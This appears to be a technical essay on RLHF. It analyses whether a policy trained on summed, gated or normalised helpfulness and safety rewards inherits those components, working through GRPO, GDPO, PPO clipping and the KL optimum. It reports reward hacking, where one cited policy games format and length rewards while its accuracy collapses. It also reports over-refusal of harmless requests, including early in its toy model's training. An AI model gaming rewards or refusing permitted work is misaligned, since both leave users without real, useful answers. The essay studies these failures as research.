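# Whether a policy trained on a summed or gated reward can inherit the reward's components

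## How two reward models are combined into one training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. In the basic version, a second network, called the reward model, learns to imitate these judgements and gives each response a score. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers use two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The training algorithm accepts only one number per response, so they have to merge the two scores before training the language model. It is not clear whether the finished model contains separable parts that correspond to the two rewards.

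### The training loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard vocabulary. A prompt is the text that goes into the language model. The model samples a response, meaning it draws one at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same prompt can yield different responses. Researchers call the model the policy and write it π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. "Policy" here means only this probability distribution, not a plan or a set of principles.

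To build a reward model, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a network to score each response so that the difference between the two scores predicts the choice. The predicted probability that annotators prefer the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first response scores 1 point higher, and 95% when it scores 3 points higher.

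The policy then generates responses to a large set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Raw scores are hard to use alone because some prompts are easier to answer well than others. The algorithm therefore uses the advantage, which is how much higher a response scored than the policy's expected score for that prompt. One simple estimate subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best has an advantage of about 1.33, the worst has about −1.33, and the middle two have exactly zero.

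In the policy update, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

A × ∇θ log π(y | x).

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes response y more likely. The advantage A is a single number that sets the sign and size of the step, and the reward model affects the policy only through A. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The two middling responses in the example do not change the policy.

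Without some restraint this loop goes wrong in a familiar way. Reward models have errors, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual warning that a policy trained to maximise the score alone may exploit them. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and penalise the trained policy for drifting away from it. The quantity to maximise becomes

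E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β sets how much drift from π_ref lowers the reward. For a response that training has made ten times as likely, the log difference is about 2.3. In *Llama 2*, the report on a family of open models from Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set β at 0.01 for the smaller chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones, so the tenfold increase would lower the reward by roughly 0.023 or 0.012. They found that the penalty helped keep training stable and avoid responses that score well with the reward model but badly with people.

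The KL penalty is less common than it used to be. Lambert notes that many teams who train reasoning models on checkable answers turn it off entirely. When it is on, the final policy depends on both the reward and the reference policy. This makes it harder to tell what the policy inherited from the reward models, because a habit such as refusing dangerous requests may already have been in the reference policy.

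### Why developers train separate helpfulness and safety models

Helpfulness and safety can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which presents a training method from Peking University, illustrates this with the question "How to become a serial killer". One response refuses and mentions the legal risks. The other follows the instruction more completely and is better structured, which makes it both more helpful and more harmful. An annotator who has to pick one overall winner must weigh the added helpfulness against the added harm, and there is no reason to expect annotators to agree on how to do that.

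Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed less when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%) than when they ranked helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time, so agreement was about 12 points above chance for the combined preference and 19 for helpfulness alone. The researchers also checked the quality of a tenth of the work, and their approval rate fell from at least 90% to below 80% under the combined scheme. A policy trained on the combined preferences became notably more helpful, but it gained much less in harmlessness than the policy from Safe RLHF. These results come from one annotation project with one set of guidelines, and the gaps are moderate. They are decent evidence that separate questions produce cleaner labels, but what a policy does with the scores is a separate question.

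Touvron and colleagues separated their reward models for a related reason. A single model would have to pick the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, since it should favour thorough instructions for baking bread but not for making bombs. On safety test pairs, their safety model picked the response annotators preferred 64.5% of the time, against 62.8% for the helpfulness model. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model reached 63.2% and the safety model only 56.2%. Each model did better on its own kind of pair, but the safety model led by less than two points on safety, so the two rewards already overlapped before they were combined. One likely cause is that each model also trained on the other's kind of data. The helpfulness model's training data included safety comparisons, and helpfulness comparisons made up a tenth of the safety model's.

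A policy rewarded only for safety can score well by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small Qwen model with a safety classifier as a source of reward. To prevent over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, the developers added a helpfulness scorer and rewarded a low refusal rate. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) addressed the same problem by rewarding safety on harmful prompts and task completion on harmless and ambiguous ones. This gave a better trade-off between safety and refusal than using one general preference reward for every prompt.

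Developers do not always train on both scores in one run. Lambert describes recent pipelines that train specialist models, more than ten each for Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, and then distil them into a single student. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps separate scores for helpfulness and harm, leaves the language model frozen, and trades the scores off while the model generates text. The two scores clearly stay separate in this setup because the model is never trained on them. Whether they stay separate is harder to determine when the model is trained on both.

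### Four combination rules

Each reward being combined is a component, and the formula that turns the component scores into one number is the combination rule. The helpfulness score is h and the safety score is s. Safe RLHF replaces the safety model with a cost model, whose score c has the opposite direction from s and is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

- A weighted sum adds the scores, with weights that the developers fix in advance: R = w₁h + w₂s.
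- A gate uses one score or the other according to a condition, as in Llama 2: R = s if the condition holds, and R = h if it does not.
- A product multiplies the scores, as in the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-5: R = h × s.
- A sum with an adjustable weight, the rule in Safe RLHF, charges for harm at a rate λ that changes during training: R = h − λc.

The weighted sum is the simplest of these methods, but it has well-known problems. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that developers must tune the weights by hand and that the components may push the policy in conflicting directions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that scale matters too. If helpfulness scores range over ten points and safety scores over one, equal weights still give helpfulness more influence. The same guide lists other options, such as ranking the rewards in strict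 priority, or keeping a set of policies that strike different balances and choosing among them afterwards.

### Three grades of inheritance

The claim that a policy has inherited a reward component could mean three quite different things, and evidence for the weakest is easy to mistake for evidence for the strongest.

Behavioural inheritance concerns only what the policy does. A policy has it if its choices vary with each component in the way that component rewards. To show this, an experimenter would need one set of requests that are equally easy to satisfy but differ in how much harm the answer would do, and another set that are equally harmless but differ in what a useful answer looks like. The policy should refuse more often as the harm increases in the first set, and match the detail of its answers to what is useful in the second. A policy that refuses every prompt containing the word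 "kill", including a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, fails the test because a sound safety score would depend on the harm rather than the word.

Mechanistic inheritance is the stronger claim that separable internal parts of the policy carry the influence of each reward component. Observing responses cannot establish this, since a single computation could in principle produce the same responses as two separate ones. The experimenter has to intervene on the network's internals. The claim has support if suppressing one part removes refusals of dangerous requests but leaves ordinary helpfulness about the same, while weakening another part reduces helpfulness but leaves those refusals about the same. It lacks support if every intervention that damages one of these behaviors also damages the other.

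Motivational inheritance holds when those parts also count as distinct drives, and theories differ on what that requires. It presupposes mechanistic inheritance, because without separable parts nothing could count as distinct drives. Separable parts are not enough, however. A spam filter may have one part that responds to links and another that responds to capital letters, but few people would say it has two motives.

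### The dispute

The argument for a single objective starts with the policy update, where the reward appears only as the number A. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. A correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format can receive the same total, and the update then treats them alike. In one run, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the policy settled on short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong.

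The paper aims to diagnose a training failure and takes no position on what objectives a policy ends up with, but its argument extends naturally to that question. If the developers had instead trained one reward model that output the same totals, every update would have been identical, given the same sampled responses. The policy therefore has no way to learn how many reward models produced the total, and if it acquires an objective at all, the total is the natural candidate. The experiment also complicates this view, because the policy did not follow all the components equally. Its behaviour came to follow format and length closely, while correctness declined.

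Defenders of the opposing view can accept that argument about the update and still point out that the total reward depends on the prompt and the response. The total rises with useful detail when the prompt requests a recipe, and with refusal when it requests a poison. The components respond to different features, meaning properties of the prompt or response that a network can represent and act on. A network that represents the difference between the two requests can learn to respond one way when a feature is present and another way when it is absent. These conditional patterns are sub-policies, and the policy can learn them without anyone labeling them. The remark by Touvron and colleagues about adversarial prompts gives this some support, because if a single reward model must distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones to score responses well, training a policy on those scores favors learning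 the same distinction.

OpenAI's product rule suggests that one combined reward can encourage two distinct kinds of behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the model can earn a high reward either by doing what the user asked or, where a direct answer would score badly on safety, by offering safe alternatives. However, before the reinforcement stage began, OpenAI had already trained the model on examples of three response modes (a direct answer, a limited answer, and a refusal with redirection). If the finished policy has distinct modes, these examples may have contributed as much as the reward.

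A policy with a single objective can still behave differently in different circumstances, just as a chess player who attacks in one game and defends in the next still has only the goal of winning. Conditional behaviour doesn't by itself refute the claim that a policy has a single objective, which is why the debate tends to move from the policy's responses to the inside of its network.

A third position holds that there is little to argue about. One person describes the policy as helpfulness held in check by safety, and another as a single rule to be useful except where that would do harm, but both expect it to answer and refuse the same requests. Physics students split a ball's flight into horizontal and vertical motion because it makes the sums easier, but they could use other axes, and a reward can also be split in different ways. If h is the helpfulness reward and s is the safety reward,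 the total h + s is also the total of (h + ½s) and ½s, and the update is the same for either split.

This last argument is strong for the reward but weaker for the trained network, because the network is a physical mechanism that researchers can take apart. If suppressing one part of the network removed refusals and left useful answers intact, researchers could have predicted that result from the split into helpfulness and safety but not from the alternative split.

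## What a policy update receives when rewards are added

Of the four combination rules, the weighted sum looks the most favourable to keeping the components separate, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The average update under a summed reward therefore has a helpfulness term and a safety term. This falls well short of showing that training writes the two rewards into the policy separately, and the algorithms that developers use satisfy the identity only in part.

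### The gradient of a sum

Training tries to raise the expected reward, J. For a single prompt x, this is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all possible responses y. The reward R does not depend on the network's parameters θ, so a change in θ affects J only by changing how often the policy gives each response. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which gives

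∇J = E[R(x, y) ∇θ log π(y | x)].

Subtracting from R a number that depends only on the prompt leaves this average unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and the average of ∇θ log π(y | x) is therefore zero. If the number is the policy's expected reward on that prompt, the difference is the advantage A, and the formula becomes the average of the update A × ∇θ log π(y | x).

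Now suppose that R = w₁h + w₂s, with fixed weights. The expected total is the same weighted sum of the expected scores, so the advantages and the gradients add up in the same way:

A = w₁A_h + w₂A_s

∇J = w₁∇J_h + w₂∇J_s.

For example, suppose both weights are 1 and the policy's expected scores on some prompt are 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety. A response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety has advantages of 2 and −0.5. These add up to 1.5, which is also the difference between the response's total of 3 and the expected total of 1.5. A KL penalty adds another term to the gradient, but this term depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so it belongs to neither component.

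The identity describes one step from one setting of the parameters. After that step, both component gradients are computed from a changed policy, whose responses already reflect both rewards. Training on the sum for a thousand steps does not generally produce the same policy as training on each reward separately for a thousand steps and adding the two sets of parameter changes. So even in the ideal case, the identity does not imply that the finished policy is the sum of a helpful part and a safe part.

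### Equal totals and equal gradients

Suppose a detailed response to a risky question scores 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, while a cautious response scores 0 and 1. Both total 1, so they have the same advantage whatever the expected total for this prompt, and the update multiplies their gradients by the same number.

The two gradients still point in different directions because the responses contain different words, but those directions depend only on the text and the network. The scores affect only the multiplier, which is the same for a response that gained two points for detail and lost one for harm as for a response whose only point was for caution.

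Different pairs of component gradients can add up to the same total gradient, just as different pairs of rewards can add up to the same total reward. If the total gradient on two parameters is (3, 1), helpfulness may have contributed (2, 0) and safety (1, 1), in which case the two rewards do not conflict. Helpfulness may also have contributed (0, 4) and safety (3, −3), in which case they push the second parameter in opposite directions. A researcher who has both reward models can work out which case occurred, but the parameters change by the same amount in both.

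### What averaging over many prompts can recover

A single response cannot show which component produced its reward, but many responses sometimes can. For example, a policy might answer questions about household jobs. The helpfulness model gives 2 points for numbered steps, and the safety model gives 1 point for a warning. The policy includes each half the time, independently, so the four combinations are equally common.

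| Numbered steps | Warning | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 | 1.5 |
| yes | no | 2 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | 1 | −0.5 |
| no | no | 0 | −1.5 |

Responses with numbered steps have an average advantage of 1, and those without have −1. The difference of 2 equals the reward the helpfulness model gives for numbered steps. For warnings, the averages are 0.5 and −0.5, and the difference of 1 equals the reward the safety model gives for a warning. If one parameter controls only how often the policy writes numbered steps, its average update comes entirely from the helpfulness reward, because warnings are equally common in responses with and without steps and their effect cancels.

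The simplest policy of this kind makes a response's probability proportional to exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂), where f₁ is 1 if the response has numbered steps, f₂ is 1 if it has a warning, and both are 0 otherwise. The expected gradient for θ₁ is then the covariance between the reward and f₁:

∂J/∂θ₁ = 2 Var(f₁) + Cov(f₁, f₂).

When the features are independent, the covariance term is zero. Each variance here is 0.25, so θ₁ receives 0.5 and θ₂ receives 0.25, in the same 2:1 ratio as the rewards.

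This stops working if the steps and the warning always occur together. Every response then totals 3 or 0, and both parameters receive 0.75. A reward model that gave 3 points for numbered steps and ignored warnings would have produced the same updates, and more data would not help because no response has one feature without the other. Weaker correlation causes a milder version of the problem. If both features are present or both absent in 90% of responses, θ₁ receives 0.70 and θ₂ receives 0.65, even though steps are worth twice as much as warnings. Later updates can correct this, but only through the 10% of responses that have only one of the features.

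Overlapping rewards are common in practice. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write Python programs. These included 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. A program that passes every test also earns the other three, so only programs that fail a test can earn some of these four rewards without the rest. If every sampled program with valid syntax had also compiled, a reward of 0.10 for valid syntax and none for compiling would have led to exactly the same updates.

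Averaging also separates features rather than reward models. If the helpfulness model in the household example deducted half a point for each warning, the update to the parameter for warnings would reflect only the net half point, not that one model added a point and the other deducted half. This matters for Llama 2, whose two reward models overlapped. The example also assumes that each parameter controls one feature. In a real network, most parameters affect many features, so one parameter's update will usually mix contributions from both rewards even if the features are independent.

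### Clipping and group normalisation

Everything so far concerns the plain policy gradient. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm used for both Llama 2 and Safe RLHF, adds a limit on how far the policy can move on one batch of responses. Let ρ be the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

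where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A response with a positive advantage gets no further push once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage gets no further push once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

The sign of the advantage decides which clipping limit applies, so the additive identity does not always hold. Suppose a response has a helpfulness advantage of 2 and a safety advantage of −1, ε is 0.2, and earlier steps have made the response 1.3 times as likely. An algorithm that clipped the two terms separately would drop the helpfulness term, which is past its limit, and keep the safety term, so the response would become less likely. PPO adds the advantages first and gets 1. The response is past the limit for positive advantages, so PPO makes no update from it. The two procedures agree on the first step of each batch, when ρ is 1. After that, they can differ only in the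 case that matters most here, when the helpfulness and safety advantages have opposite signs.

A different complication comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes

A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The top of this fraction is still additive. The bottom is not, because the variance of a sum includes a covariance term:

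Var(h + s) = Var(h) + Var(s) + 2 Cov(h, s).

Suppose each score has a variance of 1. If the covariance is 0.8, so helpful responses also tend to be safe, the standard deviation of the total is about 1.90, and a response one point above the mean has an advantage of 0.53. If the covariance is −0.8, the standard deviation is 0.63 and the same response has an advantage of 1.58. The advantage from a point of helpfulness therefore depends on how safety scores vary among the other responses. It also depends on the scale of each reward. In an example from Hu and colleagues with three rewards, one widely spread reward contributes 91.1% of the total variance, even though the other two are closely correlated with each other.

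Within a single group, dividing by the standard deviation changes the length of the update and leaves its direction alone. Across groups it changes how much each prompt counts, so the full update is no longer a sum of helpfulness and safety gradients with the weights that the developers chose. (Touvron and colleagues rescaled Llama 2's combined score with a related step called whitening, while Safe RLHF estimates separate advantages for reward and cost before merging them.)

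An experiment in *CorrGRPO* suggests that the weighting of prompts can matter a great deal. It trained tool-using agents on the sum of two rewards, one for completing the user's task and one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The paper's method replaces the covariances in GRPO's denominator with correlations. This multiplies the advantages in a group, and therefore their clipped terms, by the same positive number, so for a given policy it changes the length of each group's reward gradient but not its direction. On Agent Security Bench, which was not part of the training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 64.75% of tasks with no attack present before training, 30.00% after GRPO and 59.75% after the modified version. The gap between the two methods was smaller for the other models, at 10 points for Qwen3-8B and about 4 for Qwen2.5-3B, so the size of the effect is uncertain.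 Still, the models kept different amounts of usefulness under the two methods, even though the reward components and their nominal weights were the same.

### How GRPO merges different reward combinations

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, shows this in the smallest case, with two responses to one prompt and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Each response totals 0, 1 or 2, so there are six possible pairs of totals if order does not matter. The last column shows the paper's proposed method, also called GDPO, which normalises each reward before adding them.

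| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |

GRPO reduces the six combinations to two patterns. With only two responses, the mean lies halfway between their totals and the standard deviation is proportional to the gap, so dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap and keeps only its sign. Liu and colleagues argue, convincingly, that when the other response satisfies neither reward, a response that satisfies both should produce a stronger signal than one that satisfies only one.

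Larger groups retain some of the size of the gap, but different sets of scores can still receive the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on image captions, proves that adding rewards before normalising them is many-to-one for any group of three or more. If the other responses in the group are fixed, a response's advantage depends only on its weighted total, because its scores affect the group's mean and standard deviation only through that total. Any two sets of scores with the same total therefore receive the same advantage, as do those of the detailed and cautious responses, (2, −1) and (0, 1).

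If the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, it is exactly the sum of the component advantages, and the additive identity holds again, apart from clipping. The policy can still fail to learn one of the components. Liu and colleagues tested this version of GRPO on a tool-calling task with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using one reward for correct calls and one for the required output format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 29.26%, slightly below standard GRPO's 30.18%, but 0% of responses were correctly formatted, against 76.33% for standard GRPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The correctness reward may also have outweighed the format reward, since it ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

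### Normalising each reward first

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) reverses the order of the two operations. For each reward, it subtracts the group's mean for that reward and divides by the group's standard deviation for that reward. It then adds the results and rescales them across the whole batch, so that the advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. With two rewards, the sum before the last step is

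A = (h − mean h) / σ_h + (s − mean s) / σ_s.

On the tool-calling task, the 1.5B model averaged 32.81% accuracy when trained with GDPO, compared with 30.18% with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.66%, compared with 76.33%. The gains were smaller for the 3B model, from 39.20% to 40.87% in accuracy and from 81.64% to 82.23% in correct formatting.

The mathematics experiments use two competing rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives results on AIME, a difficult school competition.

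| Model | Accuracy: before / GRPO / GDPO | Over the length limit: before / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for all three models, but with either method all three ended up less accurate on AIME than before training. The models reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell during that time. On easier tests the difference between the methods was smaller, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead, as with Qwen3-4B on AMC (85.2% to 84.3%). When a third reward for bug-free programs was added, GDPO's main gains were shorter answers and fewer bugs, and the share of tests passed barely changed.

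In the same paper, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 moved GRPO's over-length rate on AIME by no more than 0.4 points, and the weight had a clear effect only at 0.25. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's accuracy with the 7B model from 53.1% to 57.7%, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. A component's weight in the formula is evidently a poor guide to its influence on the policy if one reward is much easier to earn than another.

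Other researchers have had mixed results with separate normalisation. Ye and colleagues trained a captioning model on equally weighted rewards for accuracy, coverage and good writing. Normalising the rewards separately raised the model's score on DCScore, a test of correct and complete descriptions, from 43.3 before training to 52.0, while adding them before normalising lowered it to 38.0. *Two is better than one* (2026) changes only the order of these steps and finds that accuracy stays at its peak with separate normalisation, but peaks early and then declines when the rewards are added first. It attributes this to joint normalisation giving less weight to whichever reward varies less.

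However, Hu and colleagues found almost no difference between GRPO and GDPO on programming tests at three of four model sizes. At 1.5B, for example, GRPO averaged 35.59% and GDPO 35.40%. GDPO showed a clear gain only at 7B, where it averaged 48.88% to GRPO's 47.28%. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the benchmark, and GDPO scored higher than GRPO at 1.5B (33.82% to 32.55%) but lower at 3B (35.58% to 36.27%).

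He and colleagues also explain how separate normalisation can do harm. Once a policy has mastered one reward, the remaining differences in its score are mostly noise. GDPO divides them by their own small standard deviation, which makes them as large as the real differences in a reward that the policy is still learning. In one of their examples, deviations of 0.05 become normalised scores of 1.41 and reverse the ranking of two responses. This can happen in any group where one reward hardly varies, so it seems to explain the mixed results better than chance alone, though random variation between runs could account for the smaller gaps.

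### Whether separate normalisation preserves the components

GDPO keeps more information about the rewards than GRPO does, but the two-response table suggests that it doesn't preserve the components. When the totals are 0 and 1, the better response has satisfied one of the two rewards, and its GDPO advantage is 0.71 regardless of which one. The advantage reflects the size of the gap between the responses, but the policy can't recover from it which reward caused the gap.

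Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses in which they say GDPO does reflect which reward the points came from. One reward gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, and the other gives 0, 0 and 1, so every response totals 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's are also all zero, at least with equal weights, although the paper says they would be non-zero. Each score from the second reward is 1 minus the score from the first, so the two sets have the same standard deviation and their normalised values cancel exactly. The same happens to the detailed and cautious responses if they are the only two in the group.

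Adding a third response can give the two responses different advantages under GDPO. If the third response is useless but harmless, with scores of 0 and 0, the advantages before the batch rescaling are 0.15 for the detailed response and 0.42 for the cautious one. If it is instead somewhat helpful and somewhat harmful, with scores of 1 and −1, the detailed response gets 0.42 and the cautious one 0.15. The totals are the same in both groups, so GRPO would compute the same advantages for both. The order reverses under GDPO because a point counts for less when the scores for that reward are more spread out, and the third response changes which reward has the more spread-out scores.

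This reversal weakens the argument that a single reward model with the same totals would have produced the same updates. The argument holds for plain addition but not for GDPO, because no single model that scores each response on its own can rank the cautious response higher in one group and the detailed response higher in the other. Having two rewards therefore does affect GDPO's updates. But the effect depends on which other responses the policy happened to produce, and it would be strange to call that a preference for helpfulness or for safety.

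A more basic limitation is that GDPO still reduces the rewards to one number per response. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that the rewards are already combined when the update takes place. *BalCapRL* proves that two responses with equal totals will generally have different advantages under separate normalisation. This is consistent with the limitation, because a function that turns several scores into one number must still give some different combinations the same value, and GDPO changes which combinations those are. GRPO and GDPO also apply a response's advantage to every token in it, so a sentence that earned the safety point gets the same multiplier as a sentence that earned the helpfulness points.

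GDPO also cannot separate features that always occur together. If every answer about a household job has both numbered steps and a warning or has neither, the two rewards have identical values after normalisation, even though one gives 2 points and the other gives 1. Their sum is twice either one, so once GDPO rescales a batch of such prompts, the update is the same as for a single reward for numbered steps alone.

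## When separate input features produce separate sub-policies

Even when each feature gets its own update, it is hard to know what many such updates produce. For a summed reward with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the ideal probabilities of all responses, but it doesn't show how a network computes them.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, the ideal policy maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Moving a little probability from one response to another changes both terms. At the maximum, no such move can help, which means that the quantity

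R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalised text generation, gives the full proof and shows that this maximum is the only one. When β is 1, a response that scores one point more than another has its odds against that other response multiplied by e, or about 2.7.

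Now let R = h + s, with any weights already included in the two scores. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(h(x, y) / β) · exp(s(x, y) / β).

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a summed reward is proportional to the reference policy multiplied by one factor for each reward component. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, a sum of two rewards acts like two independent pieces of evidence about which response to give.

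In terms of whole policies, the same result is that π* is proportional to π_h × π_s / π_ref, where π_h is the optimum for helpfulness alone and π_s is the optimum for safety alone. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied a version of this in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on each reward, combined the copies' predictions during text generation, and compared the result with PPO on the weighted sum. The combination generally reached better trade-offs on a summarisation task but was worse at balancing harmlessness and humour on an assistant task. Overall, the two methods performed roughly similarly, as the formula predicts, at least according to the reward models used for scoring.

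The product describes the policy's output probabilities, and the network's parameters may not factor in the same way. Shi and colleagues show that under a KL penalty, it may be impossible to get the optimal policy from any weighted average of the single-reward policies' parameters. With three equally weighted objectives, multiplying the policies' predictions earned 12.8% more reward than averaging their parameters.

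Real training also only approximates the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO-style methods and GRPO optimise surrogates for this objective. The KL coefficients used in practice are tiny. At Llama 2's β of 0.01, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, so a practical run almost certainly stops far short of the optimum. When teams turn off the KL penalty, the formula no longer describes the optimum, because nothing stops the policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring response.

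### Why the policy does not determine the split

Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

R(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Someone who knew the trained policy, the reference policy and β could therefore work out the total reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. They could go no further. Moving half of s into h left the total unchanged in the opening dispute, and the same holds for any function g of the prompt and the response:

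h′ = h + g and s′ = s − g.

The optimum π* is therefore the same. The single-reward policies change, because π_h gains a factor of exp(g/β) and π_s loses it, but their product doesn't. Since g can be anything, infinitely many pairs of rewards share one optimal policy. In the extreme case g = s, the first component is the whole reward and the second is zero everywhere.

Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour have studied a related problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value.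 It shows that two rewards produce the same agent if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, which adds a bonus for reaching a state and subtracts it on leaving, by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, or by both. For a policy that gives one response and stops, the two rewards can differ only by a constant for each prompt.

Those results are about identifying one reward. Even if the total reward is known perfectly, the policy's behaviour alone doesn't determine how that reward splits into components. Determining the split also takes information from either the reward models or the network's internal organisation.

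### The two-cue example

A two-parameter policy is enough to show how the organisation can matter. Half of its prompts are harmful (z = 1) and half are harmless (z = 0), and it either complies with or refuses each one. Complying earns 1 point for helpfulness on every prompt and −3 for safety on harmful prompts. Refusing earns 0 for both. The reference policy complies half the time, and β is 1.

The policy complies with probability σ(b + wz), where σ is the logistic function used to train reward models. The comply-logit, b + wz, is the logarithm of the odds of complying. The policy's two cues are the presence of a request, which is constant, and the presence of harm.

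With an evenly split reference policy and β = 1, the optimal comply-logit is the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing. This is 1 for harmless prompts and 1 − 3 = −2 for harmful ones, so b = 1 and w = −3. The policy therefore complies with 73% of harmless prompts and 12% of harmful ones.

Each parameter now equals one component's margin, meaning the score for complying minus the score for refusing: b equals the helpfulness margin, 1, and w equals the safety margin on harmful prompts, −3. The parameters match these separate margins even though training used only the totals, 1 and −2, which is about as clear a case of inheritance as a single combined reward could give.

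However, it depends on the rewards matching the parameters. Helpfulness has the same margin everywhere, and safety has no margin on harmless prompts. If complying with a harmful request earned 2 points for helpfulness, w would be −2, which combines one extra point for helpfulness with three lost for safety. It also depends on how the cue is coded. If the network had a feature that marked harmless prompts instead of harmful ones, the same behaviour would require b = −2 and w = 3, so b would mix the two rewards.

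### How the parameters get there

Training starts from b = 0 and w = 0, where the policy matches the reference. For each type of prompt, the gradient with respect to the comply-logit is

p(1 − p) × (reward for complying − β × comply-logit),

where p is the probability of complying. At the start p is 0.5, so this comes to 0.25 for harmless prompts and −0.5 for harmful ones. The parameter b affects both types, so its gradient is their average, −0.125. The parameter w affects only the harmful half, and its gradient is −0.25.

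Both numbers are negative, although b eventually has to rise to 1. At first the policy refuses harmless prompts more often too, because complying lowers the reward by half a point on average and w has not yet grown large enough to separate the two types. With a step size of 1, compliance on harmless prompts drops from 50% to 47% after one step and 45% after three, and it doesn't get back above 50% until the ninth. Over-refusal can therefore appear early in training even when the safety reward doesn't penalize harmless answers.

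Because gradients add, we can also split the first step by reward component. Helpfulness contributes 0.25 to b and 0.125 to w, and safety contributes −0.375 to each. Both rewards change both parameters, and helpfulness moves w in the wrong direction. The parameters match the components only at the end, after training has corrected the remaining errors on the two types of prompt.

### The same behaviour without a safety parameter

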